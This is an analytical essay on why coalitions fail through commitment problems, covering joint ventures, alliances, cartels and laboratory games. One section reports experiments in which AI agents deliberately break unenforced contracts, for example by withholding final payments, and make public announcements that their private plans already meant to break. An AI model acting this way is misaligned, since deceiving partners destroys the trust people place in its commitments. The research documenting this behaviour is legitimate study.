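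The best sign that penalties matter even where courts exist is Kogut's finding that joint ventures were more stable when the partners had other business agreements with each other. If closing a venture would save a firm 2 but cost it 5 in other business with the same partner, the firm will keep the venture going. But firms that do a lot of business together may also be better matched, so the comparison does not show how many ventures survived because partners feared losing other business.

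### Promises that a contract cannot contain

Many alliances exist to develop something new, so the partners cannot describe in advance what each will have to do. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Alliances Fail* notes that the product may not even exist when they sign. The partners therefore use what economists call an incomplete contract, which leaves some duties open and may instead oblige them to coordinate and make decisions together as events unfold.

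An enforceable contract can still leave the partners in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each own half of a venture. Sending its best engineers would cost either firm 6 and raise the venture's value by 10. If both firms send them, each receives half of the added 20 and gains 4 after subtracting its cost. But each firm receives only half the value its own engineers add, so sending them brings it 5 and costs it 6. Both firms therefore send mediocre engineers, and neither gains anything. The contract can require ten engineers with certain qualifications, but a judge could hardly tell whether they were the firm's ten best.

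The problem can end in a buyout. If A buys B's half for 2, A can send its own best engineers and keep the full 10. After paying for the engineers and the shares, A is left with 2, the same as B. Both prefer this to gaining nothing, but an enforcer who could recognise good engineers would have let each gain 4. Because the buyout would be recorded as a profitable sale, a count of failures that excludes all buyouts misses some commitment problems.

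Joint ownership of a venture can reduce the partners' temptation to cheat. Kogut compares it to nuclear deterrence, because each partner's investment is a hostage that it may lose if it performs badly. Yet he also observed that partners often try to do as little work as possible while taking money out in ways other than sharing the profit. Suppose a venture earns 40 and splits it evenly between A and B. If A raises the price of the parts it supplies by 10, the venture earns only 30. A's income rises from 20 to 25, with 15 from its share and 10 from the parts, while B's falls to 15. Kogut's remedy is to pay both partners mainly through dividends, so that their income depends mostly on the venture's profit.

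Know-how is harder to protect. Kogut advised firms to assume that any technology they shared would leak. They should sell the technology to the venture if they could put a price on the loss, and not share it if they couldn't. A firm that follows this advice avoids being cheated but may give up a venture that would have benefited both sides.

*Partner-based opportunism, interface structure, and performance efficiency*, a survey of 361 alliances, links opportunism to lower efficiency. "Opportunism" here means that a partner pursues its own advantage at the other's expense. An inefficient alliance can last for years, so the survey does not show how many alliances opportunism ends.

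### Contracts that let a partner leave

Courts cannot stop a partner from leaving an alliance if the contract allows it. Hanisch (2024), in *Strategic Alliance Governance Through Termination Provisions*, analysed 1,576 contracts between biopharmaceutical firms. Some let a partner leave only under certain conditions, such as when the other side had not made a reasonable effort. Others let a partner leave "for convenience", without giving a reason. A firm that uses such a right breaks no promise, so its exit belongs in neither the broad nor the narrow count.

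These clauses can still create a commitment problem. Suppose a laboratory must spend 10 on equipment for a client who has promised to pay 15 and values the work at 20. The equipment would fetch only 4 elsewhere. Once the laboratory has bought it, the client can threaten to leave unless the price falls to 6. The laboratory would accept, since 6 is more than 4, and would lose 4 overall. If it foresees this, it will not buy the equipment, and each firm will miss a gain of 5. The University of Groningen's *Can't We Just Get Along?* (2025), Hanisch's own summary of the research, warns that partners may use exit rights to extract better terms and that the fear of a sudden exit can discourage investment.

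Firms accept this risk because a conditional exit right may be worse. Hanisch found that rights to exit for convenience were more common when the technology was more uncertain. Ideally, the client could leave only if the technology had failed, but the two sides might never agree in court on whether it had. An unconditional right avoids that dispute but weakens the commitment.

### Do contracts drive out trust?

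If courts cannot enforce vague promises, partners have to rely on trust, habit and the prospect of future business. Many researchers saw this relational governance as a substitute for contracts. They reasoned that firms that trust each other would not need a long contract, and that insisting on one might signal distrust and make the other firm distrustful too.

Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, argued that contracts and relational governance reinforce each other. A contract makes clear what each side expects, while trust and shared norms help the partners deal with what it leaves out. In survey data on information services deals, managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to rely more on relational governance, and using both was associated with better performance. However, managers may put more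 work into both when a deal matters more to them.

In Hanisch's contracts, the client was less likely to have a right to leave for convenience if the firms had worked together before. Leaving out that right makes a contract more binding, so these partners combined trust with a stronger legal commitment rather than substituting one for the other, as Poppo and Zenger would expect.

The balance may also change over the life of an alliance. Keller, Lumineau and colleagues (2021) found that a disruption alters the trade-offs between ways of governing an alliance. A survey could therefore classify the same alliance differently depending on whether it was taken before or after a crisis. They also found that contractual arrangements can be informal and relational ones formal. For example, partners might write down how often their managers will meet, though neither would sue over a missed meeting.

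If contracts and trust reinforce each other, courts will help least where partners distrust each other most. In that case, a better enforcer could prevent some of the failures that happen despite courts.

### The share left for commitment problems

A record that a venture dissolved does not show whether a partner broke a promise, or whether both partners would have stayed if that partner had kept it. Without that information, commitment problems could account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the dissolutions.

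Partners' own reasons for ending alliances make the highest figures for commitment problems unlikely. *Termination of Alliance*, a study of 48 technology alliances, finds that they often ended because the partners saw poor prospects for future cooperation or too little joint benefit. Enforcing a contract cannot make an unprofitable project worthwhile. But some of these alliances may have produced little benefit because the partners held back their best people, so commitment problems could still account for a substantial share of failures.

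The broad count, which includes broken promises of effort and good faith that no court could have enforced, plausibly covers 10 to 50 percent of dissolutions. The lower figure applies if courts and reputation deter most breaches. It is close to the share of cartels that ended through cheating in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, even though cartels had no courts to enforce their agreements. The upper figure applies if half of all dissolutions followed withheld effort, misused know-how or a similar breach. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements. The narrow count would be lower, because some partners stop trying only after the venture is no longer worthwhile for them.

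The range of 10 to 50 percent also depends on leaving out sales and buyouts. In the Spanish sample, it represents about 2 to 12 of the 24 dissolutions. If all 54 exits counted as failures and none of the 30 sales and buyouts resulted from a commitment problem, the share would fall to between 4 and 22 percent. If half of the sales and buyouts did result from one, the upper figure would return to 50 percent.

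## How much do enforceable agreements raise cooperation in experiments?

Experiments can help show how the same partners would behave under a better enforcer, which the records of alliances, cartels and joint ventures cannot show. The experimenter fixes the players' interests by setting the payoff for each outcome, then lets some players make binding agreements while others can only make promises. If the experimenter assigns these rules at random, a consistent difference in cooperation must come from the enforcement.

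### Switching the commitment problem on and off

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, separately tested Fearon's two main explanations for war, commitment problems and private information. Players bargained over a prize and could fight for it instead. Quek varied whether their agreements were enforceable and, in other versions, what they knew about each other. The commitment problem strongly increased fighting, but Quek detected no effect of private information. Private information could still matter in other settings, because its effect depends on how much the players have to hide.

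Quek also tested three kinds of enforcement, which he calls exogenous, endogenous and inadvertent, and each reduced conflict. Roughly, exogenous enforcement comes from outside the game, endogenous enforcement comes from the players themselves, and inadvertent enforcement is a by-product of something else.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley studied bargaining with a declining player. In each round, player A offers player B a share of a resource. If B refuses, both pay a cost and a lottery gives the whole resource to one of them. B's odds of winning the lottery get worse after the first round. Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue.

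Suppose each round's resource is worth 1, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and B's chance of winning falls from 0.7 now to 0.2 next round. With a 30 percent chance of another round each time, fighting at once is worth 0.7/0.7 − 0.1 = 0.9 to B. Peace is worth up to about 1.06, so A can offer B enough to prevent a fight. With a 70 percent chance of another round, fighting is worth 0.7/0.3 − 0.1 = 2.23 to B and peace at most 1.40, so B fights. Both sides would do better than in a war if A could make a binding promise to give B 0.7 each round, which would be worth 2.33 to B and leave A with 1.0.

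As the model predicts, bargaining between Tingley's players broke down more often when the game was likely to continue. The effect was stronger once the players had some experience, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain it. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) independently reached a similar result with a different model. A longer future can therefore hurt cooperation when power is shifting and nobody can enforce a long-term deal, even though it helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

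Commitment problems also arise in politics without any fighting. In theory, rivals who can bargain freely should agree on whichever policy creates the most value and share the gains, whoever holds power. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this in the laboratory in *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014) and found, as they had predicted, that commitment problems hinder such agreements.

### Keeping a promise that nobody enforces

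People still keep many unenforced agreements. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2013), Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues gave pairs of students a small version of the dispute over the holy city. The prize was worth 100 points, or one dollar, and the players could not divide it. If they fought, each spent points, and a player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. Two self-interested players would each spend 25 points for an even chance of the prize, so a fight would be worth an average of 50 − 25 = 25 points to each.

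Tossing a coin for the prize was worth 50 points on average to each player, but the loser could reject the result and fight. Since fighting was worth 25 points and accepting was worth nothing, no self-interested loser should accept. The 198 participants played 30 rounds with the same partner. Some pairs had to see the toss, some could choose whether to see it, and some could choose to see it for 5 points each.

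| Version | Pairs that tossed the coin | Pairs that accepted the result, if they tossed | All pairs that avoided a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss imposed | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| Toss optional and free | 71% | 58% | 41% |
| Toss optional, costing 5 points | 26% | 76% | 20% |

Losers accepted the result of the toss 58 percent of the time when it was imposed and 78 percent when they had paid for it. Each player in a pair that stays together for 30 rounds can expect to win about half the tosses, so a loser who accepts may be relying on the partner to accept a later loss. The fee probably also put off players who did not intend to accept a loss.

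The experiment had no version with a binding coin toss. Judging by its figures, enforcing every toss the pairs made would have prevented all the fights in the first version, about half in the second, and only 8 percent in the third. Most fights in the third version happened because the pair never tossed the coin.

That 8 percent understates the effect of the commitment problem. A binding toss would have been worth 45 after the fee, compared with 25 for a fight, so many of the pairs who refused an unenforceable toss would presumably have paid for an enforceable one. The broad and narrow counts also leave out cases like these.

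AI agents based on language models have now played similar games. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), agents playing a customer and a supplier negotiated a contract and carried it out over eleven simulated weeks, with nothing to enforce it. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, each instructed to maximise its own payoff.

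To measure compliance separately from negotiating skill, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made catering contracts. Each model's partner was a program that kept its side of the contract until the model broke it. As suppliers, Gemini broke the contract in 16 percent of games, GPT in 29 percent and Claude in 42 percent. As a customer, GPT broke it in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. This raised its average payoff to 366, compared with 344 for a program that complied.

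The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so the difficulty of the terms does not explain the breaches. In an analysis of the models' written reasoning, 94 percent of the customers' breaches and 56 percent of the suppliers' appeared deliberate. Adding an instruction not to break the contract first, or a statement that the parties would deal with each other again, cut breaches to between 3 and 13 percent of games. With either addition, however, the suppliers earned much less than the program that complied, so they were not simply switching to a better strategy.

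An announcement can fail as a commitment even when both players hear it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading AI models play six games of ten rounds each, writing a private plan and making a public announcement before acting. When a model broke its announcement, its private plan usually showed that it had already intended to. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others did not, which led to a gap in payoffs that lasted from the first round to the last.

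Some agreements seem to fail because the parties forget them. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) examined rounds in which AI negotiators together took more of a resource than was available. In 41.7 percent of these rounds, the models had abandoned an earlier agreement, apparently because they failed to recall it as a limit when they acted. Either enforcement or better memory would fix this.

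### Binding payments

A simple binding agreement can solve the prisoner's dilemma without forbidding shirking. In the earlier example, the partners gained 3 each if both worked and 1 each if both shirked, while a lone shirker gained 5 and left the other with nothing. If each partner first makes a binding offer to pay the other 2.5 for working, the payments cancel when both work and each still gains 3. A partner who shirks while the other works keeps only 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A partner who works while the other shirks gets 2.5, which is more than the 1 from shirking too. Each partner therefore does better by working, whatever the other does.

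James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested offers of this kind with students, and Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin later did the same. Both teams found that players cooperated considerably more when they could make such payments.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared payment contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and a game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the contract version, every player proposed a set of payments, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect only if everyone accepted it. The table scales payoffs so that 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

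| Arrangement | Average payoff | Payoff after users switch to the more successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with a detailed history of their past play | 23% | – |
| New partners each round, with a simpler history | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Payment contracts | 80% | 100% |

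Contracts therefore recovered almost four-fifths of what the players lost by having no arrangement. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually abandon models that earn less. Once the weaker models are gone, repeated play does about as well as contracts. This suggests that enforcement helps most when partners are strangers or differ in ability, and much less when capable players expect to meet again.

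All the arrangements can in theory support full cooperation in these games, but in practice the results differed widely and sometimes fell far short of it. For example, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. The more detailed history also led to worse results than the simpler one.

Contracts raised cooperation much less in *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six AI models on 1,535 written scenarios about dangers such as arms races and election manipulation. Without help, the models chose the action that was best for both parties together 62 percent of the time. Telling them in a paragraph that a binding agreement existed raised this by only 3 percentage points, whereas a trusted mediator who recommended actions raised it by 31.

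In some scenarios, the contract made things worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Describing a contract raised the crash rate from 6 to 38 percent, because models often went straight when told the other driver would swerve. A promise to swerve only if the other driver is bound to do the same would avoid this.

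One-sided commitments can also prevent agreements between people. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014) set out to test a model in which two parties negotiate over a shared benefit and each knows only its own costs of contributing. In the model, they are less likely to agree if one binds itself in advance.

### Signing when the gains are unequal

In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues used, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

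A contract that fines the second player 11 for keeping the proceeds, and pays the fine to the investor, solves the commitment problem. Keeping all 20 would then leave the second player with only 9, so that player shares. But the second player might demand a contract that gives them 14 of the 20 and the investor 6, which is still better for both than 4 each. The players have to settle on one of many enforceable deals.

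In the other three games, at least one proposed contract won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. The trust game was the exception, and it was also the game in which most models wrote poor contracts. Only half to two-thirds of their proposals would have made cooperation a rational choice, compared with 83 percent of Claude's.

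In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) examined unequal bargaining power more directly. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One started with red chips and the other with blue, and each also had two green chips for neutral squares. A player scored 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, but nothing if it didn't reach the goal. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, and across six models they broke 32 percent of these promises.

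On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract. A contract that automatically transferred chips for named squares raised that rate to 79 percent, while a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn, lowered it to 46 percent. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither usually covered enough for the players to finish. But players with the ordinary-language contract were more inclined to think it had settled everything, so they made fewer of the trades they still needed.

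On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and score 70, while the other needed help. The best joint score was 140, so a deal giving the stronger player 80 and the weaker one 60 would have benefited both. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The models often agreed to cover the same number of squares for each other, even though the stronger player needed the deal much less. A stronger player that understood its position would have asked for more or refused to sign.

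When contracts transferred points instead of chips, the models' agreements were much less even. On 39 percent of the unequal boards, only one player received anything from the other for finishing. Stronger players who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer gained a net 7.4 points on average. Better enforcement can therefore raise the stakes in bargaining over shares, as in Fearon's model, where states hold out for the better of two deals.

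The same experiments show that keeping promises and signing contracts are separate abilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke only about 1 percent of its unenforced promises, the fewest of the six models. It also accepted the fewest contracts, 67 percent compared with an average of 86 percent, and appealed to fairness in 74 percent of its negotiations, compared with 39 percent for the others. Enforcement would make such a player only slightly more reliable and would not resolve its objections to the terms.

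Other models may sign agreements too readily. Sajja and Zimmermann's models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in 15 percent of cases a model accepted a deal that would leave it worse off than no deal even if both sides kept to it. In one of the least predictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A breach of a contract that would leave one side worse off even if both kept to it belongs only in the broad count.

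People's sense of fairness also depends on how they came to be in the stronger position. In the experiment *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, one player, the proposer, could offer another money not to fight, and the other could take the money and fight anyway. Pairs were 44 percent more likely to avoid conflict if they had earned their roles than if the roles were assigned by chance. Proposers who had earned their position made larger offers, and larger offers more often kept the peace. But when such an offer failed, the proposer spent more on the fight. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference.

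### From the laboratory to real coalitions

The last column gives the percentage of the shortfall from full cooperation that contracts removed in the AI experiments. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the measures differ.

| Experiment | Without a contract | With a contract | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, binding payments | 7% of the possible gain | 80% | 79% |
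| Wyse and colleagues, automatic transfers on boards where each needs the other | 61% of pairs finish | 79% | 46% |
| Cobben and colleagues, contracts described in the prompt | 62% of choices are best for both | 65% | 8% |
| Wyse and colleagues, contracts in ordinary language on the same boards | 61% of pairs finish | 46% | None |

The 79 percent figure comes from games with a few simple actions, where one contract clause can remove the whole temptation to defect. The board game is more like a real joint project because players have to work out which promises they will need. Even there, enforcement was automatic and never missed a move the contract covered, whereas real enforcers make mistakes and arrive late, as some peacekeepers did.

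These figures come from experiments and are not shares of real coalition failures. The games are designed with payoffs that leave room for a deal, and no outside shock can remove it, so almost every failure in them is a commitment problem, a disagreement over terms or a mistake. If unenforceable promises caused half of all real failures and contracts prevented 46 percent of those, contracts would prevent 23 percent of the total.

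Small stakes probably make people look more trustworthy than they would be in a real crisis. The losers in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment gave up a fight worth about 25 cents, and the average participant earned $25.24, including a $20 fee for taking part. A student loses little by accepting a bad coin toss to stay on good terms with a partner, but a rebel who disarms may die if the other side cheats. Fewer rebels would therefore trust the same unenforced promise, and enforcement would make a bigger difference.

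For AI players, the result depends heavily on instructions and wording. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation without a contract ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, so a contract could raise cooperation greatly in some models but barely in others. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91 percent of the time. Most of the experiments also told the models to maximise their own score, so they do not show how strongly a misaligned system's own goals would tempt it to break a promise.

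## How do unobserved cases distort the failure rates?

Historians mostly see the coalitions that formed, and sometimes only those that a war or a prosecutor exposed, whereas a laboratory experimenter sees every pair of players, including those who refuse to sign anything. If the coalitions historians see differ systematically from the rest, selection biases the failure rates. This problem affects every historical estimate so far, though not always in the same direction.

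### Coalitions that never formed

Both the broad and the narrow count leave out partners who distrust each other too much to sign anything. The counts therefore miss the most severe commitment problems and make such problems look rarer than they are.

Conflicts of interest also stop coalitions from forming, and leaving out those cases overstates the share of failures caused by commitment problems. The record understates that share only if distrust accounts for a larger share of the coalitions that never formed than of the recorded failures.

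Failed negotiations give some idea of what the missing cases look like. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XII-7*, a discussion of Paul Poast's book *Arguing about Alliances*, reports that many alliance treaty talks failed because the countries could not agree on terms. Poast stresses two obstacles, incompatible war plans and attractive alternatives to a deal, which are both closer to conflicting interests or disagreement over terms than to distrust. But governments that expect a partner to cheat may never open talks, so even a complete list of failed negotiations would miss many commitment problems.

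Partners who trust each other completely might not sign a treaty. According to Long's *A Winning Proposition?*, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argue that states turn to formal alliances when they have trouble keeping informal agreements. The United States and Israel fought Iran together in 2026 without a mutual defence treaty. If such pairs are common, a sample of treaties will overrepresent partners who worry about each other's promises, and will therefore overstate how often coalitions in general have commitment problems.

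### Promises that cost little to keep

Distrustful partners can also sign a treaty that requires very little of them. Many scholars of international law, known as the managerial school, have found that states usually comply with regulatory treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They blame most violations on unclear wording, governments' limited capacity or changes beyond governments' control. They recommend technical help and better ways of settling disputes instead of punishment.

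Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted most of these findings but not the conclusion. They compared it to the reasoning of an imaginary school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She attends concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, hears equally few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals waste money. She overlooks the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier music.

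A treaty's difficulty depends on its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrated the importance of depth with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. The countries can agree on equal cuts, and if one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a set number of periods.

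As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. At an interest rate of 5 percent a period, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

Suppose that neither country could keep up a punishment for more than two periods. They would sign the 5 percent cut and honour it, but weak enforcement would have kept them from a treaty worth several times as much to both. A researcher would find perfect compliance and no punishment, and might infer that enforcement was unnecessary. The commitment problem would have made the agreement smaller instead of making it fail, so the problem would not show up in a count of failures.

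Downs and colleagues found many shallow agreements. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was not building any and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. The second strategic arms agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it.

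Three later arms treaties fit the argument less well. They eliminated intermediate-range missiles, sharply reduced conventional forces in Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 percent, all without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. Their reply is more convincing for the two treaties of the early 1990s than for the missile treaty of 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse.

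Downs and colleagues also argued that the causes of violations are easier to study than the causes of compliance. Treaties that tempt states to cheat may be rare, but they should produce a large share of the breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, was unusually ambitious and had no enforcer. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000. Unclear wording can't explain ships that exceeded a stated tonnage. A list of breaches is therefore better evidence of how often commitment problems cause failure than a high rate of compliance is.

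### Alliances that attackers choose to test

A defence pact faces its main test only when somebody attacks a member. In Alastair Smith's 1995 model, a potential attacker considers whether its target's ally will fight, so it tends to leave states with reliable allies alone and attack those whose allies look unreliable. Long explains that Smith expected almost all alliances to be reliable, because states form only those that benefit them. Smith therefore thought that wars gave a misleading sample of alliances.

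This bias makes allies look less trustworthy than they are, but another bias partly offsets it. Smith (1996), in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, found that states with unreliable allies were more likely to surrender if attacked. When they surrender at once, there is no war in which to observe the ally's failure. For example, Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions without fighting in 1938 after France abandoned it, so France's failure does not appear in a list of wars.

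Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable. Attackers target 5 percent of the states with reliable allies and 30 percent of those with unreliable ones, which makes 4 attacks on the first group and 6 on the second. If every target fights, allies keep their word in 4 of 10 wars, so the observed reliability rate is 40 percent, although the true rate is 80 percent. If half of the 6 targets with unreliable allies give in without fighting, only 7 wars take place, and the observed rate rises to 57 percent.

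The distortion could be especially large for recent decades. Storm calculates that war tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. For the United States, the figure was 5 of 19. The rate per test suggests that allies honoured 14 percent of the tested alliances in the later period. The share of all alliances that were reliable would then be about 3 percent if every untested alliance was unreliable and about 84 percent if every one was reliable. Part of the apparent decline in reliability after 1945 may therefore come from a change in which alliances were tested.

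But an attack does not prove that an alliance looked weak. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) reanalysed 58 crises since 1885 in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, issued a counter-threat on the target's behalf. The challenger went ahead anyway in 24 of them. In those 24 crises, defenders allied with the target were slightly more likely to fight (correlation 0.17). Yet across all 58, challengers were less likely to back down when the defender and target were allied. That correlation was only −0.12, but the effect was statistically significant once Fearon controlled for other features of the crises.

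Fearon's explanation is that a challenger with little interest in the prize will not threaten a state whose ally is likely to fight. A challenger that makes the threat anyway has already taken that risk into account and wants the prize badly. Trade between the defender and the target did not fit the pattern. It made the defender more likely to fight, but it did not make the counter-threat less likely to work.

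Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In 1903, Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts, believing the United States was very unlikely to resist. When President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration. In July 1914, the German chancellor apparently thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia, but supported Austria's ultimatum anyway. Russia's mobilisation was a more believable threat than Roosevelt's, but it failed to prevent war.

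The choice of cases can change the results even when researchers agree on definitions. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34 of the 58 crises they compiled, or 59 percent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein kept only 10 cases from Huth and Russett's data and found at most 2 successes. They required strong evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the defender to resist. Fearon pointed out that this rule removes challengers who were only probing and would have backed down easily.

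Fearon's argument implies that the promises of credible allies face unusually hard tests. An ally that would have fought a half-hearted attacker may abandon its partner when the attacker is determined and the war will be costly. If, before the attack, the parties still judged the treaty worth having, such a breach belongs in both the broad and the narrow count.

The selection Smith describes may instead favour breaches caused by changed interests. Long reports Brett Ashley Leeds's suggestion that other states can see the changes that weaken an alliance, such as a new regime, and may attack because of them. Many of the alliances tested by war would then be ones whose members no longer wanted the same things, and their breaches belong only in the broad count. Selection into war therefore probably raises the rate of broken promises, but it could raise or lower the share due to commitment problems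 in the narrow sense.

### Cartels that left a record

The evidence on cartels has a similar weakness. Levenstein and Suslow warn that no sample of cartels is random. The samples depend on the laws of the time, and some are "literally selected by prosecutors". According to most published estimates in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, the authorities uncover between 10 and 33 percent of cartels.

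Cartels that last longer give investigators more time to find them. Suppose there are 100 fragile cartels, each with a 50 percent chance a year of collapsing because a member cheats. Another 100 are stable, each with a 5 percent chance a year of collapsing because new producers enter the market. If investigators catch a tenth of the surviving cartels at the start of each year, they will eventually find about 18 of the fragile ones and 69 of the stable ones. Fragile cartels make up half of the total but only 21 percent of those discovered, so cheating looks much less important in the discovered cases than it is.

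Historians of older, legal cartels face a similar problem. A cartel that lasted thirty years and had a permanent office is more likely to have left minutes and correspondence than one that collapsed after two meetings, so the surviving records would also make cheating look rarer than it was.

Amnesty programmes bias the sample in the opposite direction, because they bring in cartels whose members betrayed one another. A sample with many amnesty cases may exaggerate how often members talk to the authorities, even if it understates how often they secretly cut prices. A new programme can also frighten the weakest cartels into dissolving at once, so that the ones investigators find next are unusually durable.

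Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...* models how cartels form, collapse and are discovered. The model limits how far off an estimate of the yearly chance of collapse could be when it is based only on discovered cartels. Setting a similar limit for the share of collapses due to cheating would require data on causes as well as dates.

### How much the missing cases could matter

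The coalitions that never formed could change the overall answer more than any of these biases. Suppose 100 possible coalitions would benefit their members if everyone had compatible aims and kept their promises. Distrust stops 40 from forming, and incompatible aims stop another 20. Of the 40 that form, 12 fail, 3 of them because a member breaks a promise.

Suppose a historian studies only the coalitions that formed and attributes 3 of 12 failures, or 25 percent, to commitment problems. If distrust kept another 40 coalitions from forming and incompatible aims kept 20, counting those as failures raises the share to 43 of 72, or 60 percent. If those two numbers were reversed, the share would be 23 of 72, or 32 percent, but the historian would see the same record.

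| | Distrust stops 40, incompatible aims stop 20 | Distrust stops 20, incompatible aims stop 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded failures due to commitment problems | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all failures, including coalitions that never formed | 60% | 32% |
| Share of all failures that enforcement would prevent | 47% | 26% |

The 60 missing coalitions outnumber the recorded failures by five to one, so the overall share of failures due to distrust depends mostly on why those 60 never formed. The overall share is higher than the recorded share if distrust stopped more than a quarter of them, or more than 15.

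The last row is lower because a coalition that forms with the help of an enforcer can still fail for another reason. In the example, 9 of the 40 coalitions that formed failed without a broken promise. If the 40 that distrust kept from forming would fail at the same rate, enforcement would save 31 of them, plus the 3 that broke up over promises, for a total of 34 of 72, or 47 percent. The true figure could be lower, since partners who distrust each other may also be badly matched in other ways.

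The full share also depends on what counts as a possible coalition. Any two firms could in principle form a joint venture, but most have nothing to gain from one. Adding 100 such pairs to the first version of the example, and counting each as a failure caused by incompatible aims, would cut the full share from 60 percent to 25 percent (43 of 172). It makes more sense to include only parties that seriously considered working together, but those are hard to identify if they never began to negotiate.

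### Finding the missing cases

Records of failed negotiations are the most direct evidence. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combines original data on failed European alliance talks between 1860 and 1945 with data on the treaties that states signed. It finds that offers to cooperate on trade made an agreement more likely.

Even this result does not show what would otherwise have stopped the talks. A trade concession may settle a disagreement over terms by compensating a state that is unhappy with its share of the benefits. It may also make both sides' promises more believable by giving them something to lose if they break the alliance. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need records of what the negotiators feared.

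Researchers can use a change in the law to estimate how many coalitions distrust prevents, without asking anyone to explain their motives. If 40 coalitions formed each year before courts began to enforce their agreements and 60 formed each year afterwards, distrust had probably been preventing about 20 a year, provided nothing else had changed. Researchers could check whether something else had changed by looking at similar industries or countries where the law stayed the same. They would also have to compare how much members committed to in each agreement, since better enforcement might lead to more ambitious coalitions instead of more of them.

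World trade underwent such a change in 1995. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto both the ruling and any retaliation, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, created that year, made approval of both automatic unless every member objected. The same negotiations produced much deeper cuts in trade barriers. Downs and colleagues believed that members would not have accepted these cuts without stronger enforcement. They saw a similar pattern in Europe, where governments strengthened the European Court of Justice as they integrated their economies. But neither case is a clean test, because the governments chose the enforcement and the deeper cooperation together. They may have built stronger institutions because they had already come to want closer ties.

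Failure rates after an outside guarantor arrives are also hard to interpret, because guarantors, like peacekeepers, choose where to go. We can learn more when a guarantor leaves for reasons unrelated to the coalition, such as a revolution at home. If previously stable coalitions then begin to fail, they probably depended on its protection. To learn about coalitions that never formed, researchers would also have to count how many new negotiations begin when a guarantor arrives and how many stop when it leaves.

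## What commitment mechanisms might AI systems have that people lack?

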